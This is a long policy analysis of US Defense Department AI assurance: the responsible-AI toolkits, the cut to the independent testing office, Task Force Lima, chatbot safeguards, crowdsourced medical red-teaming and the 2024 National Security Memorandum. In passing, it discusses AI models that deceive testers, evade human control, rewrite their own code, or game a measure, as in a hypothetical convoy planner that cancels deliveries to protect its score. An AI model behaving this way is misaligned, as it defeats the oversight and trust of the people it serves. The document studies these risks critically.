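There is little evidence of how often teams used the toolkit or changed a system because of it. CDAO said an earlier version of the web application did not store users' answers. Teams could save their work as a file, but CDAO could not see their answers from the site alone. CDAO wanted to measure how responsible AI affected mission success, but a dashboard for tracking projects was still in development in 2024. CDAO's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Toolkit*, a later version of the site, let teams save projects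 in accounts and share workspaces.

Training materials and vendor marketing suggest some interest in SHIELD. Robinson and Hanna (2023) had groups discuss the risks of an AI system and then work through part of SHIELD. Pryon, a software company, matched its deployment method to the assessment. Neither example shows that SHIELD prevented a failure.

GAO's survey of ten military AI projects offers better evidence, though it is still indirect because GAO did not measure use of the toolkit. Some officials were unsure about continuous monitoring, the last SHIELD activity, which suggests that the department's terms were more widely adopted than its routine checks.

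### The cut to the independent testing office

A SHIELD assessment is a team's review of its own project. Congress created a more independent check on major weapons in 1983, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The office oversees tests of whether weapons, with or without AI, work in realistic conditions, and it reports on the results.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that the law did not require. He wrote that these functions affected the department's ability to deploy the best systems "rapidly and effectively." He estimated the savings at $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense (2025), and also ended contractor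 support. DefenseScoop quoted him as wanting troops to "get what they need faster."

The office had 94 staff before the order, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Military Times reported a new limit of 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The memo appears to include that leader among the 30 civilians, so the new total was 45 or 46, a cut of just over half. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), citing GAO, reported a larger cut, from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, and a budget cut of almost 80 percent. The two counts are compatible because the larger one covers all authorized civilian posts, including any that were vacant.

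Robert Behler, who ran the testing office during Trump's first term, told USNI News that 30 people could not do all the work Congress required, according to CBS News. The Project On Government Oversight, an advocacy group, reported in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* that the office had dropped 99 programs from its oversight list, including operational testing of the Army's new rifle.

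GAO reviewed the changes a year later at the request of a Senate committee. It found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. GAO warned of "undocumented shortfalls" in new equipment, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

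The gap was especially wide for weapons the department was trying to field quickly. In fiscal 2024 the testing office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of one fast-track acquisition route. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active projects on that route. GAO's findings show that the department weakened an independent source of evidence while its AI toolkit remained voluntary. They don't show how many of the projects left off the list used AI, or that any weapon failed because of the cuts.

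In earlier briefings, CDAO defended assurance because it would help get useful AI to troops. Hegseth applied the same standard when he cut independent testing, because he thought part of it delayed useful weapons. He may have been right about some reviews, since GAO did find more efficient processes. But removing an outside check makes it harder to find problems that the faster process misses.

### The responsible-AI team after 2024

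CDAO lost staff and status in 2025. DefenseScoop reported an exodus of senior leaders and technical employees, and later found in budget documents that the office had abolished its chief technology officer's directorate. That year the department also moved CDAO, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under its research and engineering branch. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* criticized the move for treating AI as a research project, but Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the new arrangement let CDAO move "much more quickly."

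The responsible-AI team survived at least some of these changes. The National Cryptologic Foundation's biography *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, written after the department adopted its War Department name, still gives Johnson's title as chief of responsible AI. It credits his division with leading red-teaming of frontier AI for the department, and says the Trump administration's AI Action Plan featured the toolkit prominently. These claims come from a speaker's biography, but they suggest that the new leadership did not simply shut the team down.

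CDAO changed how it described the toolkit. By September 2025, it was using the name Reliable Artificial Intelligence Toolkit on the toolkit's own site, although a separate CDAO page, *Responsible AI (RAI) Toolkit*, kept the older name into 2026. That page offered help with "risks and ethical considerations." By August 2026, CDAO had replaced it with *AI Assurance (AIA) Toolkit*, which offers help with risks and assurance of a product's "efficacy." The newer page still names the ethical principles, so CDAO narrowed its promotion of the toolkit without withdrawing the policy. CDAO's separate *AI Assurance* page, meanwhile, contained only the words "Coming Soon."

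A 2024 briefing slide showed a "GATE" filter that displayed the most essential questions. Johnson's *Operationalizing AI Assurance* gave the same function to a "Rapid Deployment Toolkit" in 2025. He summarized his team's work as "Build Trust, Drive Adoption, Field First." His opening slide kept Hicks's words about winning because of American values but omitted her reference to China.

Hegseth put the new priority more bluntly, saying "Speed wins; speed dominates," according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He gave CDAO 30 days to create measures of how fast its leading projects were deploying AI, and required reports at least monthly after that. That schedule gives program managers a clear reason to count deployments and less reason to spend time on voluntary risk assessments.

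### What Johnson meant by alignment

In his 2025 briefing, Johnson listed three conditions shaping AI assurance: the pace of technological change, a shortage of trained staff, and the "nascency of alignment tradecraft & testing," meaning that such methods were at an early stage. He did not define alignment in his slides.

Elsewhere, CDAO usually used the word to mean compliance with the ethical principles. Johnson may have meant that the department was still learning to test for that compliance. But the toolkit was already more than a year old, and he also listed frontier-AI red-teaming among his team's activities, so he more likely meant the behavior of AI models, including whether they follow their users' intentions. This isn't evidence that he was thinking of models having hidden or unintended goals.

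Johnson's explanation of responsible AI leaves the same uncertainty. He wrote that it ensures systems do what they are supposed to, don't do what they are not supposed to, and have warfighters' trust. Both a model pursuing a goal nobody chose and a truck classifier that mistakes a tractor for a launcher would fail this test.

He proposed crowdsourcing the work, automating it and drawing on several disciplines. CDAO had already tried crowdsourced testing of language models, and a department release that Creative News and Views (2025) reposted called continued testing critical to improving generative AI for military missions. Many testers can find bad answers that a small team would miss, but adding testers does not by itself make the trials more like real use.

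## Task Force Lima and generative AI

The Defense Department set up Task Force Lima in August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to work out how the military should use generative AI. Generative AI models produce text, code, images or other content. The task force concentrated on large language models, which learn from large collections of text and can attempt almost any request. That range makes them hard to test within a defined use, as the department's "Reliable" principle requires. An officer could use the same chatbot to summarize a maintenance manual and to compare plans for an amphibious landing.

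Hicks signed the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She wrote that the department had to explore the technology while finding ways to protect against its risks. The task force was to speed up promising projects, connect scattered research, study what changes training and policy would need, and work with industry and other agencies. It could recommend rules, but other offices would have to adopt them.

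Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo led the task force within CDAO. At the launch, CDAO invited staff across the department and the rest of the federal government to submit possible uses through an online portal. By November, the task force was exploring more than 180 of these uses, according to DefenseScoop.

### Fifteen areas of use

The task force eventually sorted its work into 15 priority areas, which CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* lists under two headings:

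- **Warfighting:** helping commanders make decisions and direct their forces; planning operations; intelligence; cyber operations; information operations; military logistics; developing and testing weapons; and uncrewed vehicles and other autonomous systems.
- **Enterprise management:** writing and securing software; purchasing; legal work and compliance; managing health care information; personnel; finance; and the department's wider supply chain.

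The consequences of a mistake vary widely across this list, and sometimes within a single entry. A language model could support an uncrewed aircraft by drafting its maintenance log or by helping to steer it. At a February 2024 symposium, Lugo avoided questions about whether language models could control autonomous weapons, The Washington Times (2024) reported. If a model selected and engaged targets by itself, the weapon would fall under Directive 3000.09.

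### Findings and recommendations

CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* names four technical problems that limit where the department can use generative AI. Models "hallucinate," producing false statements that read like true ones. Nobody can fully explain how the models arrive at an answer. They also have security vulnerabilities, and methods for testing the models are still limited. CDAO concluded that leaders should deploy the technology only where it is well suited, and that users should understand its limits before relying on it for safety- or security-critical work.

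Two other risks involve sensitive information. Staff might paste it into a commercial chatbot, which the department calls a spill. A model might also combine unclassified facts into something that should be classified, such as a unit's location worked out from fuel orders, leave schedules and local news. This is known as classification by aggregation, and CDAO recommended more research on it. To reduce spills, CDAO wanted to expand secure military chatbots so that staff had less reason to use public ones.

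Much of the summary is about obstacles to adoption. Even the most advanced pilot projects were short of computing power, and purchasing rules written for hardware did not suit software that changes every few months. CDAO recommended more pilots with embedded testers, and licenses for frontier models. It also wanted faster decisions on the "authority to operate," the formal permission a system needs to run on a military network, and suggested using generative AI to help with the process. It recommended recognizing and rewarding leaders who started responsible pilots.

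CDAO also proposed closing the task force and dividing its work among permanent offices. It took the lead on new ways to test generative AI and gave a supporting role to the department's independent testing office, which Hegseth cut by about half the following May.

In the summary, CDAO quotes the October 2024 National Security Memorandum inconsistently. It gives what is plainly the same passage, on using AI with safeguards, in two different wordings, both in quotation marks. It also quotes a phrase about change in the field as a "transformational shift" in one sentence and a "paradigm shift" in the next. Nobody seems to have checked the quotations against the original, although the department was asking its chatbot users to do this kind of checking.

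### Rules for people who use chatbots

CDAO issued interim guidance in the autumn of 2023 and kept the text internal, but a spokesperson described the main points for DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*. CDAO discouraged outright bans and asked each part of the department to document the risks of a particular use, justify the ones it accepted and plan to reduce the others. Lugo said public chatbots were still useful for tasks that didn't concern operations, such as first drafts of documents.

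CDAO followed this on July 12, 2024, with the memorandum Guidelines and Guardrails to Inform Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence. Radha Plumb, then head of CDAO, told Defense One (2024) that such limits would let different parts of the department experiment on their own and practice "responsible risk-taking" within clear boundaries. CDAO had made the same argument for its Responsible AI Toolkit.

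*United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows how one service turned this policy into duties. It refers to the July memorandum for model types and risks. The table combines the Marine Corps' rules with the 2023 interim guidance.

| Hazard | What users have to do | What developers and commands have to do |
|---|---|---|
| False or biased output | Check every output before using it, and accept responsibility for the result | Test repeatedly, because the same prompt can produce different answers |
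| Data leakage | Keep classified and controlled information out of public tools, and enter only material approved for release | Obtain approval before a system on the military network uses government data to build or retrain a model |
| Manipulation by adversaries | Follow the existing cybersecurity rules | Record the source and version of training data, and obtain security approval for the system |
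| Overreliance | Start from distrust, and label documents that contain AI output | Show users which systems rely on generative AI, and let them reject what it produces |

The rules are strongest on data leakage because users can follow them exactly. A clerk can tell whether a document is approved for public release. Ordinary users have a harder time detecting manipulation. Lugo acknowledged that researchers were still learning how much of a model's training data, or of other people's prompts, someone could extract with clever questions. The Marine Corps mostly left that problem to developers and security officials.

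A policy can easily require users to check every output, but checking takes time. If a model condenses a 200-page report into one page, a careful reader can compare each statement with the report, but must read much of the report to find out what the summary left out, which takes back some of the time the tool saved. A reader who has found no errors in the last 50 summaries will also be tempted to skim the next one. The Marine Corps made users responsible for the output they accept, which gives them a reason to be careful, but it did not require commands to measure how many errors users catch.

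Neither Task Force Lima's summary nor the Marine Corps' guidance mentions a model that deceives its users, pursues a goal of its own or takes an action nobody authorized. The guidance comes closest in calling for safeguards against "potential anomalies" and for tests that a system operates as expected. Executive Order 14110, which the guidance lists as a reference, had already warned of models evading human control through deception.

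The omission is understandable for the tools troops were using in 2024. A chatbot that writes text for a person to read has few ways to act in the world, and checking a false answer against a source works whether the model was mistaken or misleading. This check is much weaker for an agent, a model that can use other software and carry out a series of steps. If a convoy-planning agent sends orders directly to drivers, a person who reads its report afterward may not learn of a bad decision until the trucks have left. Several of the task force's 15 areas, including cyber operations and autonomous systems, could involve agents.

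### The generative-AI toolkit

CDAO released its GenAI Toolkit on December 11, 2024, to help project leaders apply the July memorandum. It keeps the structure and much of the content of the Responsible AI Toolkit, with new or altered questions for each stage of a project and 33 additional tools. CDAO described it as a technical resource for parts of the department, which would govern their own projects.

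Its most distinctive addition is a prescreening guide for deciding whether generative AI suits the job. For instance, a team that wants a chatbot to schedule supply convoys might conclude that ordinary routing software would be cheaper and easier to verify, and use a language model only to explain the schedule to drivers. That decision would remove a hazard through design, which is the preferred approach in system safety.

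Plumb again linked trust to speed, saying in the announcement that turning the rules into a toolkit would help new capabilities to be "rapidly deployed." A week earlier, the Marine Corps had told its commands to make sure that developers and users applied suitable risk frameworks, and named the original Responsible AI Toolkit as one. Including a voluntary product in a service's orders can make it nearly compulsory.

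### Safeguards in the first military chatbots

The department began fielding chatbots before it had the memorandum or the toolkit. The Air Force gave its personnel the chatbot NIPRGPT in June 2024, a month before CDAO issued the memorandum. The Army deployed a system from the company Ask Sage that could draft formal purchasing documents. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon domesticated the chatbot* (2024) described three safeguards that had become common by the end of the year.

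Both systems ran on closed networks, which reduces the risk of leaking what users type but does not affect whether the answers are correct.

Developers also had several models check one another. Ask Sage offered more than 150 models, and Breaking Defense wrote that two completely different models were unlikely to make the same mistake. This is a good safeguard if the models' errors are independent. In that case, if each of two models is wrong on 5 percent of questions, both will be wrong on 0.25 percent, or one in 400. But models from different companies may have learned from the same websites. If both learned the same false claim, they can agree on a wrong answer, and their agreement will make a user more confident in it.

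The remaining safeguard was to have models work from selected documents, often through retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a trusted collection for passages related to the user's question and gives them to the model with the question. The model can cite a page for the user to check. This helps with both false output and poisoning, in which an adversary plants errors in a model's training data. It doesn't eliminate either problem, because a model can misinterpret an accurate document and most of its information still comes from its original training.

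Breaking Defense concluded that none of these safeguards was certain to work, but that the Pentagon now felt safe enough to go ahead.

### Scale AI's evaluation framework

CDAO had meanwhile hired the company Scale AI to develop a way to test language models for military work. DefenseScoop (2024) reported in February that the contract would last a year. Scale AI was to measure models' performance, give troops real-time feedback and build evaluation sets, which are collections of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. One task was organizing the findings of after-action reports, which units write to record what went well or badly in an exercise or operation.

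An evaluation set of this kind could give the department a test it needed, one tied to a particular use. Experts might take 500 old after-action reports, agree on the main findings of each, and count the findings a model missed or invented. The result would be far more useful to a commander than the model's score on a general knowledge exam. But success with after-action reports would be weak evidence that the model could do intelligence analysis.

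Scale AI planned to add these military benchmarks to its own testing platform. Scale AI's *Test and Evaluation Vision* describes the company's general method, which combines model evaluations with continued monitoring and red-teaming. The company divides evaluations into capability, or "helpfulness," and safety, or "harmlessness." It looks for qualities including factual accuracy, sound reasoning, and the avoidance of bias and toxic language. Safety in this scheme mainly concerns what a model says to its users.

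The announcements described what Scale AI would deliver, but CDAO doesn't appear to have published any scores from the work. The company called itself the leading testing partner for frontier AI developers, so it had customers among the firms whose models the military might buy. That is a reason for the department to check Scale AI's tests, though it doesn't make them unsound.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urged the department to go beyond evaluations led by vendors or improvised by offices. It proposed standard safety thresholds for procurement, continued benchmarking after deployment, a shared repository of tests, and measurements of how well people and AI work together. These measurements would address overreliance directly by testing whether users catch the model's mistakes.

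### Red-teaming models for military medicine

The most detailed test CDAO has made public concerned medicine. Humane Intelligence, an organization that runs crowdsourced evaluations of AI, conducted the test as part of CDAO's Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming program. An earlier exercise in spring 2024 offered participants cash rewards for finding problems.

More than 200 people took part in the medical exercise, according to a department release that OrangeSlices reposted as *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. They included clinicians and health care analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. The participants compared three popular language models, which the department did not name, for two possible uses, summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They recorded more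 than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases.

Clinicians were well placed to do this. A nurse can recognize that a summary has left out a drug allergy, which a software tester might miss. Someone looking for bias could give the chatbot the same symptoms twice, changing only the patient's sex or ethnicity, and compare the advice.

The total of 800 findings is hard to interpret. It averages about four per participant, but calculating a failure rate would require the number of attempts. The total also doesn't distinguish a dangerous dose from an awkward phrase, or show which of the three models did best. MeriTalk reported the findings as "vulnerabilities," although the department had called them potential vulnerabilities. Even a known failure rate would probably overstate how often ordinary patients or doctors would encounter failures, because red-teamers look for weak points.

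Red-teaming of this kind is better at discovering types of failure than at measuring how common they are. CDO Magazine reported that CDAO expected to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and tools. Matthew Johnson, who led the project for CDAO, called it a "pathfinder" that would produce test data and help check possible fixes. For example, if testers found that a model often lost track of allergies, CDAO could test the next vendor's model on several hundred notes containing allergies and count its errors.

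CDAO announced the results on January 2, 2025, three weeks after launching a new office to get generative AI into use faster. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2025) that the medical exercise complemented the new office's work.

### The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell

The new office was the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which CDAO runs with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology companies. Plumb announced it on December 11, 2024, the day the department closed Task Force Lima and released the GenAI Toolkit. The task force was due to last 18 months, but Plumb said it had made enough progress within 12 for the department to move to "actual execution." She also warned that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were adopting AI faster, and that this posed a serious risk to national security.

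The cell started with about $100 million. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches new generative AI ‘cell’ with $100M for pilots, experiments* gave this breakdown:

| Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|
| $40 million | Grants to small and non-traditional companies, with about 400 initial applications |
| $35 million | Four pilots of frontier models, two for military operations and two for office work |
| $20 million | Four digital "sandboxes," run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with the computing power to test new tools |
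| $5 million | More testing of generative AI in the department's quarterly Global Information Dominance Experiments |

Plumb said the pilots would begin immediately. Two of the sandboxes were due in January and the other two by summer, so the pilots would start before the cell had all of its new testing facilities. This may have been reasonable, because a pilot is a kind of test and the department already had secure networks to run one on. But early users would be helping to find the models' limits while using them for their jobs.

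In the quarterly experiments, military commands try out AI tools and give feedback on them, and the most successful tools go straight into use. Feedback from officers is good evidence of whether a tool fits their work, but weaker evidence of its accuracy, because a fluent false answer can please a user who doesn't know it is wrong. Plumb declined to give a date for wider deployment and said it would depend on how the technology performed. She did not give a score that a model would have to reach.

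### GenAI.mil

The department moved to general access in December 2025, when it launched GenAI.mil, a website offering commercial AI models to military, civilian and contractor staff. Google's Gemini for Government was the first model on the site. CDAO had signed a contract with Google that July, one of four it awarded to frontier AI companies in 2025.

At the launch, the department said it had certified the site's tools for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. This went well beyond the interim guidance of 2023, which let staff put only publicly releasable material into public chatbots. Such certification is evidence that a system protects the information people give it, but not that its model summarizes a contract correctly or gives sound advice about a supply plan. The department had studied hundreds of possible uses, written rules for users and run the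 medical exercise, but it doesn't appear to have published an evaluation showing that Gemini was accurate enough for particular military jobs.

Some of the earlier rules remained in use. The Department of Defense's instruction on AI in public affairs, *DoDI 5400.19*, cites the July 2024 memorandum and requires staff to verify that official information is appropriate to release before publishing it. The department also wanted to give its AI systems more data. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) ordered CDAO to enforce rules that would "further unlock our data for AI exploitation." The military services and other components must keep catalogs of their data and how to access it, at every level of classification. Better data could make answers more accurate, especially with retrieval, but a model connected to more data can also expose more if someone manipulates it or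 the access controls fail.

There is little public evidence of how well GenAI.mil performed in 2026. User counts would measure demand, but not how often the answers were wrong or how many mistakes users noticed. Error and detection rates matter more as use spreads. If staff across the department produced 100,000 summaries a day and 2 percent contained a serious error, users who caught nine in ten of those errors would still pass on 200 bad summaries daily.

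## The October 2024 National Security Memorandum

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also known as NSM-25, used "AI safety" in a wider sense than the Defense Department usually did. President Biden signed it on October 24, 2024, a year after Executive Order 14110 called for it. In it, he gave orders to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and several civilian departments, and set three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use powerful AI for national security with safeguards, and to build international rules.

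The White House published a companion document the same day, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. It listed AI uses that agencies had to avoid and precautions they had to take before other risky uses. President Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026.

### The definition of AI safety

Section 7 of the memorandum defines AI safety as the mechanisms people use to reduce harm from the "malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents, and unintended behavior of AI models." The definition also covers the systems that contain the models and the ways people use them.

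The truck-spotting model fails if it mislabels a vehicle in desert footage. Using it over snow is misapplication. An accident might begin with a correct alert that reaches the wrong unit. If a corrupt officer uses the model to find aid trucks for smugglers to rob, that is malicious use, even though the model may be working perfectly.

Reliability addresses failures and some accidents but does not protect against malicious use. A chatbot that helps a terrorist make nerve agent becomes more dangerous as its answers become more reliable. The White House's definition of AI safety is therefore broader than the Defense Department's usual one.

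Misalignment fits under "unintended behavior." The convoy planner that cancels dangerous deliveries to protect its score would count, and so would a model that deceives its testers. However, the definition doesn't mention goals. If training has left a model with the wrong goal but the model has behaved well so far, it has shown no unintended behavior. An official could still argue that the goal creates a "potential for harm," a phrase also in the definition, but would first need a way to detect the goal.

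The memorandum treats safety and reliability as separate subjects in its research orders. In one order, Biden told the Defense Department and seven other agencies to prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness. He gave interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as an example. It is one of the few approaches that might reveal a bad goal before it affects the model's behavior. In another order, he told the same agencies to prioritize research on security, robustness and reliability.

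The National Security Memorandum uses "safety" inconsistently. It often lists the term beside human rights, civil liberties and privacy, where it probably means protecting people from physical harm. It also refers repeatedly to "safety, security, and trustworthiness" but never defines trustworthiness.

### Public danger and government use

Section 3 of the memorandum is about keeping America's lead in AI, through measures such as faster visas for researchers, more computing power and better protection from spies. In the same section, the White House treats a frontier AI model as a possible threat to the public, whoever is using it. It directs the AI Safety Institute to arrange voluntary tests before release, including tests of whether a model could carry out malicious behavior autonomously.

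Section 4 treats AI as something the government needs to adopt. Biden gave the Defense Department and the director of national intelligence 30 days to form a working group on buying AI. Within 210 days of the memorandum, the group had to recommend ways to speed up purchases while keeping "appropriate checks to mitigate safety risks." Agencies also had to accelerate the "responsible approval" of AI for national security systems.

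The White House kept these two kinds of evaluation separate. The agency considering a system for a national security use, rather than the institute, was responsible for judging whether it was suitable. The agency could also run its own tests before a model's public release. This division of labor is sensible because a civilian measurement office is unlikely to know how an intelligence analyst or a submarine crew will use a model.

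But one model could go through both evaluations and be tested for different things in each. Suppose the institute tests a new model's ability to hack computers without supervision, and an intelligence agency then tests how accurately it translates intercepted messages. The agency might pass the model and install it on a classified network, where it would have access to software and data it didn't have in the institute's test. The institute was supposed to share its findings with other agencies "as appropriate," so the agency might know about the hacking result, but it had no specific order to repeat the test on its own network.

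### The nine risks

Section 4 also lists nine risks that agency heads had to monitor, assess and reduce in their agencies' use of AI. The memorandum doesn't group them, and some could fit more than one category.

| Risk | What the White House had in mind | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | Unintended danger to life or property | Reliability |
| Privacy harms | Harm, embarrassment or unfair treatment of individuals | Rights |
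| Discrimination and bias | Unlawful discrimination, including in surveillance and profiling | Rights |
| Inappropriate use | Operators who don't understand a system's limits | Reliability |
| Lack of transparency | Poor records, and secrecy that hides uses of AI from the public | Rights and oversight |
| Lack of accountability | Weak training, overreliance, and misuse that goes unpunished | Rights and oversight |
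| Data spillage | Systems that reveal their training data, including classified material | Security |
| Poor performance | Bad training, or use outside the conditions a system was trained for | Reliability |
| Deliberate manipulation and misuse | Adversaries who corrupt a system or extract secrets from it | Security |

None of the nine risks is misalignment. "Physical safety" would cover injuries caused by a misaligned system. "Poor performance" comes closer to covering the cause, because it includes systems that are "inappropriately or insufficiently trained," and a developer who rewards the wrong thing has trained a system inappropriately. But the harms listed under that heading are inconsistent results, bias and damage to decision-making. The convoy planner produces consistent results, and its performance looks excellent on the only measure its developers chose.

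The White House included unintended behavior in its definition of AI safety but left it off the list of risks for agencies to manage. The drafters may have omitted it deliberately, expecting the institute's tests to deal with it. Agencies also had to look for unlisted risks specific to each use, so an agency with staff who knew about misalignment could have added it, but nothing on the list would have prompted an agency without such staff to do so.

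### Prohibited uses

The framework applied to new and existing AI in national security systems. Separate rules from the White House Office of Management and Budget covered the rest of the federal government. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons stayed under Directive 3000.09.

Most of the nine prohibitions protected individual rights. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone. They also could not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status. Some of the prohibitions, such as the one on "unlawfully" suppressing free speech, added little to existing law. They applied only where an agency acted "with the intent or purpose" of doing the prohibited thing, so a biased model that disadvantaged an ethnic group by accident fell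 under the framework's risk management practices instead.

One of two clauses on the use of force covered estimates of civilian casualties and collateral damage before a strike. It appeared among the prohibitions but allowed AI to make these estimates under two conditions. The system needed rigorous testing and assurance within well-defined uses and throughout its life cycle, and trained staff responsible for the estimates had to oversee it with appropriate judgment and care. The wording closely follows the Defense Department's 2020 principles. Like the directive on weapons, the clause set no maximum error rate, even though a tool that missed one occupied building in 20 could contribute to many deaths.

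The nuclear clause was firmer, barring agencies from removing the human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This went further than the weapons directive, which requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment." Because the clause covered informing the president, it also applied to the earlier steps in which officers interpret warnings of an attack. AI could still help analyze radar data, but a person had to remain part of the process. The clause did not specify how much time or information that person needed.

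### High-impact uses and minimum practices

A use was high impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, rights, privacy, safety or democratic values. Agencies had to presume that a use was high impact if AI controlled or significantly influenced any of the following:

- identifying or tracking people in real time, from biometric data alone, for military or police action
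- classifying someone as a terrorist, insider threat or other security threat in a way that could affect their safety, freedom, job or rights
- deciding a person's immigration classification
- activities on the civilian government's own list of risky uses, if they took place in the United States, affected Americans or concerned immigration
- work on sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons unintentionally
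- using certain kinds of malicious software
- producing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone

The entry on malicious software came closest to addressing the fear of losing control of an AI system. It covered software designed to let AI "automatically and without human oversight write or rewrite code" in ways that risk unintended operation, to let AI spread by itself, or to let it damage critical infrastructure. Such a program could change after its release, so tests of the original version might reveal little about its later behavior. The White House allowed agencies to use such software if they took the required precautions. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not have added a senior weapons review.

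A hypothetical model that searches computer logs for insider threats illustrates the precautions. At an agency with 10,000 employees, five of whom are leaking secrets, the model flags four of the leakers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent staff, or about 100 people. Only four of the roughly 104 people it flags are leakers.

Before using the model, the agency would have to weigh the model's benefits against its risks and show that it did the job better than the alternatives. It would have to examine the data, measure any differences in accuracy between demographic groups, and test the model in realistic conditions. Where practicable, a reviewer from outside the development team would also evaluate the model. The agency would have to train the investigators, who might otherwise assume that a flagged employee was probably guilty when the real chance was about 4 percent. After deployment,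 it would have to monitor the model and review it periodically. Since the model affected federal employees, the agency would also have to notify anyone who lost access to classified information partly because of the model's output.

The agency might reasonably decide either way on whether finding four leakers justified 100 unnecessary investigations. Under the framework, it should not use a system if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, or if tests failed to confirm that the system would perform as intended and that its risks were sufficiently reduced. Agencies had 180 days to begin following these practices, which put the deadline in April 2025, three months into Trump's second term.

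Each agency's chief AI officer could waive one or more practices for up to a year and could renew the waiver, but could not grant one for a prohibited use. The officer had to conclude in writing that following the practice would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, or increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety. The officer also had to consult privacy or other officials and report the waiver to the national security adviser within three days. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had to publish their total number of waivers each year, but not what the waivers were for.

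Chief AI officers had conflicting duties. They had to enforce the framework, but also promote the benefits of AI and remove barriers to its use. An officer under pressure to deploy a tool would also decide whether a safeguard was an unacceptable barrier.

### The claim that safety brings speed

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum at the National Defense University, which trains senior officers and officials. He said that America had to deploy AI for national security faster than its rivals and could waste its lead if it did not. He also said that safeguards would help the country move faster, a claim he called "a little bit counterintuitive." "Uncertainty breeds caution," he said, arguing that people who doubt that a system is safe and reliable are slower to experiment with it or adopt it.

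An official made a related argument in a White House briefing the day before. Agencies experiment less when the law and policy are unclear, the official said, so telling them what they cannot do will "accelerate experimentation and adoption."

Hicks had made a more modest claim than Sullivan, whose argument requires safety to produce speed. In a February keynote, according to Inside Defense, she said that the Pentagon needed "speed and safety" and didn't have the luxury of choosing one, which could be true even if the two conflict. In *Remarks of Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen H. Hicks* (Hicks, 2024), delivered to a forum on responsible AI five days after Sullivan's speech, she placed the forum's work in a tradition more than 60 years old, going back to the department's support for the first academic centers of AI research. The Department of Defense's *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment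 to Responsible AI Use* summarized her theme as leadership in ethical policy for military AI.

That can happen only if doubt is what is holding people back, testing or clearer rules can settle the doubt, the answer is usually favorable, and the process takes less time than the hesitation it replaces.

Suppose commanders would take D months to trust a new tool without formal assurance. With assurance, testing takes A months, and commanders take another C months to adopt a tool that passes. If the tool fails, which happens with probability f, the developers need R more months to fix it. Assurance saves time on average if A + C + fR is less than D.

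If D is 18 months, A is six, C is four and R is ten, a tool with an even chance of failing takes an average of 15 months, so assurance saves three months. If nine tools in ten fail, the average is 19 months, so assurance adds one. If developers can't fix the problem at all, a sound process should keep the tool out of service. The numbers are invented, but they show that Sullivan's claim can be true of some systems but not others.

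The claim is strongest where the doubt is legal, which is the kind of doubt the White House official was mainly describing. An analyst who isn't sure whether she may use a chatbot to summarize intercepted emails can start the day a lawyer says she may. Even with a clear rule, finding out whether the summaries are accurate takes testing.

The claim that assurance speeds adoption is weakest where people already trust a system too much. The memorandum warned of "automation bias," the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough thought. Testing a public chatbot first can only slow down staff who already paste sensitive documents into it, though they may need to be slowed down. Task Force Lima also found delays unrelated to trust. More assurance would not have fixed the shortages of computing power or the unsuitable purchasing rules behind them.

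Sullivan used railroads as a historical example, saying that safety standards let trains run faster because they increased "certainty, confidence, and compatibility." He didn't name a particular standard, but brakes show how this can work. A train that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. If the distance to the next signal is fixed, doubling the braking rate lets the train travel about 41 percent faster with the same margin.

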